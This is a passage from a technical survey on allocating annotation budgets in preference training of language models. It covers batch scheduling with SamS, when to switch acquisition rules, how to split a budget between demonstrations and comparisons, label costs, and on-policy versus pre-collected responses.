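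Xu and colleagues reduce the work in each round by using a random sample of the comparisons. People correct labels in that sample over several rounds, and the final reward model then extends the corrections to the full dataset.

### Reordering labels already bought

A developer who already has labels can also decide when the policy trains on them. In *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025) present SamS, a method that picks 32 comparisons from every batch of 64 labelled ones for the policy to train on and skips the rest. The researchers followed 16 comparisons through 30,000 training steps and found that their relative difficulty kept changing, so an order fixed in advance would go out of date.

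SamS chooses comparisons using two small networks that take the policy's internal states as input. One predicts how useful each comparison will be, and the other estimates the error in that prediction so that SamS also selects comparisons whose usefulness is uncertain. Usefulness has two parts. The first is the drop in DPO loss from the current batch to the next. The second is higher when the policy already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin and when it is unlikely to generate the preferred response. Huang, Ban and colleagues favour wide, correct margins, the opposite of the smallest-margin rule, to avoid ambiguous or wrongly labelled pairs.

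The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| Random half of each batch | 25.2 | 37.5 |
| Half of each batch chosen by SamS | 33.6 | 42.2 |

SamS also helped when some labels were wrong. When Huang, Ban and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, test accuracy fell from about 64% to 58% with ordinary DPO and from 67% to 64% with SamS. Training with SamS took about as long as with ordinary DPO and used 18% less memory.

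SamS doesn't save any labels. It can't compute either part of its score without the oracle's preference, so the developer has to label all 64 comparisons to train on 32. Its results still matter for judging purchase schedules, because part of the gain from buying labels gradually may come from training on suitable comparisons at suitable times, which a developer could also do after buying all the labels at once. To isolate the value of gradual buying, an experiment would need a control in which the developer buys all the labels first and then reorders the comparisons for training.

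### Changing the rule between rounds

The acquisition rule can change partway through the budget. *ActiveLLM* switches from a language model's picks to uncertainty sampling after 50 labels. The results of Shao and colleagues suggest a similar switch from diversity sampling to uncertainty sampling. When they matched records from two databases of research papers, diversity sampling scored 0.632 with 0.5% of the pairs labeled, while uncertainty sampling scored zero. With 10% labeled, uncertainty sampling scored 0.926, diversity sampling 0.899, and a mixture of the two 0.981. The BAL-PM method of Melo and colleagues switches gradually, because its diversity bonus dominates until the ensemble has learned enough for its uncertainty to influence the selection. *Making Your First Choice* cites other work in which the best strategy also depended on the initial budget, but leaves open how to predict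 when to switch.

For margin-based rules, the conflicting results of Muldrew and colleagues and Yang and colleagues suggest labelling a random batch first, then large-margin comparisons while the policy is still often confidently wrong, and small-margin comparisons later. Neither group tested this sequence. By the earlier calculation of expected weights, a large-margin comparison has a higher expected weight in DPO than a tie only if the policy ranks more than half of such comparisons wrongly. The labels from each round show how often it does, so they could be used to decide when to switch. If the policy ranked 40 of its last 100 large-margin comparisons correctly, the standard error is about five percentage points, which is just enough to conclude that most of its confident predictions are still wrong.

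This check stops working once the developer labels only near-ties, because the new labels no longer show how the policy does on large margins. Choosing a tenth of every round at random, or 500 comparisons in a round of 5,000, would still provide some of that evidence. The developer could also use the random sample to check whether the policy ranks the selected comparisons correctly as often as the rest of the pool.

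## How to divide labels between demonstrations and preferences

The schedules above are for a developer who spends the whole budget on comparisons. But the supervised fine-tuning that comes first requires demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. A developer who has a budget for 10,000 examples therefore has to decide how many should be demonstrations before choosing which comparisons to label.

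With too few demonstrations, the policy stays weak and its responses are poor material for the next stage. The clearest example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt, a program or reward model scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. If every response to a prompt gets the same score, none is above average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. With four responses per prompt, each marked right or wrong, a policy that is right 5% of the time learns nothing from 81% of the prompts, compared with 12.5% for one that is right half the time. An oracle comparing two wrong answers faces much the same problem. Too many demonstrations leave little money for comparisons, and imitation alone never shows the policy which of its own answers are worse.

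### Small and large budgets

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, measured this trade-off in more than 1,000 training runs. They mainly used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, general helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics. Each run used 100 to 20,000 examples, and demonstrations made up all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of them. Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations came before DPO on the comparisons. They assumed that a demonstration costs the same as a comparison.

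With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, a larger share of comparisons worked better, often up to three for every demonstration. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations. This fourfold reduction in examples doesn't require a rule for choosing which comparisons to label, although it comes from comparing a good split with a poor one.

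Using no demonstrations also worked badly. Running DPO directly on a base model brought little or no improvement to the smaller models, and only a modest one to the larger models on mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this a cold start, but it is a different problem from margin-based rules having nothing to rank. Using less than a tenth of the budget for demonstrations raised results on analytical benchmarks by 15–20%.

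They read 50 of the mathematics answers to see why. The base model often gave an answer with no working. After 10,000 comparisons, it attempted some reasoning, but its answers rambled, averaging 568 characters against 457 in the training data. It also didn't learn the required format. With 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, the answers averaged 446 characters and followed the format much better. They suggest that DPO's divergence penalty holds back a base model that rarely reasons step by step. Lowering β helped slightly.

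The mathematics test gave the version without demonstrations an advantage because its comparisons used responses from a Llama model that had already learned from 1,000 demonstrations that the budget didn't count. All the responses in these experiments were also pre-collected, so none of the experiments measure the harm done when a weak policy generates its own poor responses.

More demonstrations don't always give a better starting point. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model improved most when reinforcement learning began from the base model, and that more than 20 steps of general supervised fine-tuning (about 10,000 examples) substantially reduced the later gain. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that the model that scores best after supervised fine-tuning is typically not the best after reinforcement learning. But *Rethinking Expert Trajectory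 Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that moving to reinforcement learning too early lowered the final score, as did severe overfitting to the demonstrations. All three studied reinforcement learning for reasoning rather than training on preferences.

There is some theory behind the need for a balance. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, analyse a simple learner that earns a reward only if it gets a whole series of decisions right. With six decisions, a learner that is right half the time earns a reward in 1.6% of attempts, and one that is right 80% of the time in 26%. Supervised training therefore shortens the initial period in which reinforcement learning makes little progress. Noisier demonstrations shift the best split towards reinforcement learning, but its best share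 doesn't simply rise with the budget. (The budget in this model is computation, not labels.)

### The near-optimal region

The exact best split may not matter much. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, look instead for every split that comes close to the best. If r is the share of the budget spent on demonstrations and P(r) is the resulting model's score, a split is near-optimal when

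P(r) ≥ (1 − ε) × (the best score from any split)

Here ε is the tolerance, and the near-optimal region is the set of splits that qualify. For example, *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) divided 20,000 examples between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train models to predict what proteins do. The scores were 0.771 with no demonstrations, 0.947 with 20%, 0.943 with 25% and 0.917 with 40%. At a tolerance of 10%, the cut-off is 0.852, so every split except the first qualifies. At 2%, only the 20% and 25% splits do.

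Wang and colleagues used the same four tasks as Raghavendra and colleagues, with Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models. Most of the models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 14 billion. Wang and colleagues tried five splits, from no demonstrations to only demonstrations, at budgets of up to 15,000 examples. They excluded budgets below 5,000 from the main analysis because those results were noisy. The second stage used DPO, and a further set of runs on the Llama models used GRPO instead.

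On most tasks, 55–75% of the range of splits came within 10% of the best result. The pattern was similar with GRPO, though less steady. But 10% is a loose tolerance. By that standard, random selection would be near-optimal in Muldrew and colleagues' test on Reddit summaries (56% against 60%), and most of the disagreement over acquisition rules would disappear.

### From small models to large ones

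The best split sometimes changed with model size, particularly in the Qwen 2.5 family. The range of near-optimal splits carried over more reliably, so Wang and colleagues suggest finding that range with a small model. The developer trains the smallest model in the family on each of the five splits at the full budget, notes which come within 5% or 10% of the best, and uses the midpoint of that range for the large model. In their tests, the resulting split was near-optimal for the larger model 94.3% of the time with a 5% tolerance and 97.1% with a 10% tolerance.

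Dividing the budget in half without a search was less reliable. The table shows the percentage of times each approach gave a near-optimal split for the larger model.

| Setting | Small model, 5% tolerance | Half and half, 5% | Small model, 10% tolerance | Half and half, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 95 | 20 | 100 | 70 |
| Llama, instructions | 95 | 40 | 95 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 90 | 60 | 100 | 100 |

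The procedure saves computation but can require many extra labels. To try all five splits of a 10,000-example budget, a developer needs 10,000 demonstrations for one extreme and 10,000 comparisons for the other, which is twice the budget. Wang and colleagues estimate that the search costs about $2 in computing on a 1-billion-parameter model and would cost about $10 on the 8-billion-parameter model. Another 10,000 human labels would cost at least $5,000. The method therefore makes most sense for a developer who already has plenty of data for a similar task, but Wang and colleagues tested transfer between model sizes, not between tasks.

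### How the tolerance widens the region

The near-optimal region generally widened as models grew, but Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that large models are less sensitive to the split. The tolerance is a fixed percentage of the best score, so a model with a higher best score can lose more points and still count as near-optimal. At a tolerance of 10%, a model that peaks at 40% accuracy can lose 4 points, while one that peaks at 80% can lose 8.

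They repeated the analysis with a fixed number of points, based on the smallest model's best score. In the Qwen family, the region still widened with model size. In the Llama family, the effect was weaker, and it reversed on mathematics, where only one of the five splits qualified for the 8-billion-parameter model. Regions still transferred better than exact optima in three of the four settings.

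A region can also look wide because training barely raises the scores. On helpfulness, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 2.0 before fine-tuning and about 2.3 at the larger budgets. A 10% tolerance puts the cut-off at 2.07, so a split could qualify with less than a quarter of that improvement. The scores come from a reward model with an arbitrary zero point, so adding a constant to all of them could put even the untrained model within the tolerance.

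### What demonstrations, labels and training cost

Wang and colleagues count only annotation costs because training is so much cheaper. They put human annotation at $0.50 to $1 per example and training compute at $0.00002 to $0.0003, so even the cheapest human label costs more than a thousand times as much as training on it. Their compute figure excludes generating and scoring unlabelled candidates, which is the main extra work in active selection.

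Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, give higher prices for preference data. The table puts the estimates together.

| Item | Price per example | Estimate used by |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | $0.50 to $1.00 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Human preference label | $0.67 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Human preference example | $1.30 | Banerjee and colleagues |
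| GPT-4o demonstration | $0.0023 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| GPT-4o preference label | $0.0011 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Model-written comparison with 32 judge votes | $0.010 to $0.019 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Training on one example | $0.00002 to $0.0003 | Wang and colleagues |

Human prices vary partly because the work does. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* took anywhere from 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair.

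When demonstrations and comparisons cost different amounts, the share of the money spent on demonstrations differs from their share of the examples. The next table shows what percentage of the examples would be demonstrations.

| Share of money spent on demonstrations | Demonstrations cost half as much as comparisons | Same price | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 25% | 3% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 9% |
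| 75% | 86% | 75% | 23% |

Wang and colleagues raised the price of demonstrations to two, five and ten times that of comparisons, and found that the near-optimal region generally widened. They take this to mean that the developer has more freedom. Much of the widening may be due to arithmetic, because at a ratio of ten to one, all three splits in the table yield mostly comparisons, a mix that Raghavendra and colleagues found works best at larger budgets. The region shrank to almost a single split in a test that measured the budget in computing time, of which DPO needs two to three times as much as supervised fine-tuning. That test covered only mathematics.

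The choice between human and synthetic labels can matter more than the split between demonstrations and preferences. Banerjee and colleagues compared the two kinds of label at equal cost on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For helpfulness, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones, and synthetic data did at least as well at every matched budget. Human data overtook it only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never overtook synthetic data. A model judged the results, which may favour synthetic data, although it agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

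Banerjee and colleagues also avoided dividing their examples by using each label twice. They used the preferred response from each comparison as a demonstration, then used the whole comparison for DPO. They didn't test this against using separate demonstrations, and Raghavendra and colleagues saw worse results in early experiments when they reused prompts in both stages.

### Pre-collected and on-policy responses

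Instead of buying more demonstrations, a developer with a weak policy can label comparisons between responses that other models have already written. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, tested when this works. They gave several models two rounds of DPO. Each round used either pre-collected responses from UltraFeedback or the policy's own responses, and they tested all four combinations. PairRM labelled both kinds. The table gives the percentage-point change in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from one further round.

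| Policy | Previous round | Gain from pre-collected responses | Gain from on-policy responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pre-collected | 0.1 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | On-policy | 2.3 | 10.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 12.7 | 5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | Pre-collected | 3.0 | 12.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | On-policy | 8.5 | 5.5 |

The Llama model, which had already been through Meta's preference training, always did better with its own responses. Zephyr had only had supervised fine-tuning, and its results depended heavily on the order of training. It reached a win rate of 33.3% when trained on pre-collected responses and then its own, but only 22.2% in the reverse order. Phi-2, a weaker model with 2.7 billion parameters, did better with pre-collected responses throughout, and training on its own responses sometimes made it worse.

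Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment has an early stage, in which the policy needs varied responses, and a later one, in which it needs good ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from the Llama model, which were better than the UltraFeedback responses but less varied. At the start, the Llama responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a first round of training, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for UltraFeedback. Length may also partly explain these results. Zephyr's answers averaged 824 characters at first and 1,903 after a round of training on pre-collected responses, so it may have been learning to write longer answers than it would have produced by itself.

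To test which stage a model has reached, they have the oracle compare the policy's responses with pre-collected ones for the same prompts. If the policy's responses win more than half the time, the policy is ready to train on them. Initially, they won 62% of comparisons for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. A developer could use human labelers instead of the oracle, since about 100 labels are enough to distinguish a 40% win rate from an even split. The test can be wrong, though. After a round of training on its own responses, Zephyr had a 58% win rate, yet pre-collected responses still helped it more.

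*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) proposes that on-policy responses help mainly on tasks with a correct answer and make little difference on open-ended ones, which is hard to reconcile with Llama's gains on general instructions. It also describes on-policy and off-policy data as complementary, and the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a production dataset of about 700,000 conversations that mixes the two. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attributes much of the advantage of iterative DPO to the separate preference model that labels the new responses, not just to the responses being new. This explanation applies less to Sun and colleagues' comparison, because the same model labelled both kinds of data.

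### Combining the split with active selection

None of these experiments on splits or response sources used active selection, so the effect of an acquisition rule on the best split for a language model remains untested.

The closest evidence comes from robots. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that a robot inferring what a person wants should receive demonstrations before it actively chooses preference questions. Demonstrations are equally informative at any point, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing them. Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used demonstrations to roughly estimate the reward and then asked questions to refine it. In simulations, this was significantly more efficient than active questions alone. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) let a learner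 choose between demonstrations and comparisons at each step, and found that demonstrations were the better choice early on and comparisons later. This order depends on reliable demonstrators, because *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that the most valuable type of feedback changes with how noisy the person is. These systems use demonstrations to infer a reward with a handful of features, while a language model imitates them directly.

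For language models, active selection would make comparisons cheaper. If a rule saves 30% of labels, as Melo and colleagues' did, a $0.67 comparison effectively costs $0.47, and a $1 demonstration costs 2.1 times as much as a comparison instead of 1.5 times. That is a small change within the range Wang and colleagues tested, so it probably wouldn't change the best split much.

The small budget is a bigger concern. Muldrew and colleagues bought at most 768 labels, and Raghavendra and colleagues' results favour buying only demonstrations at budgets that small when training starts from a base model. Muldrew and colleagues didn't test spending the same money on demonstrations.
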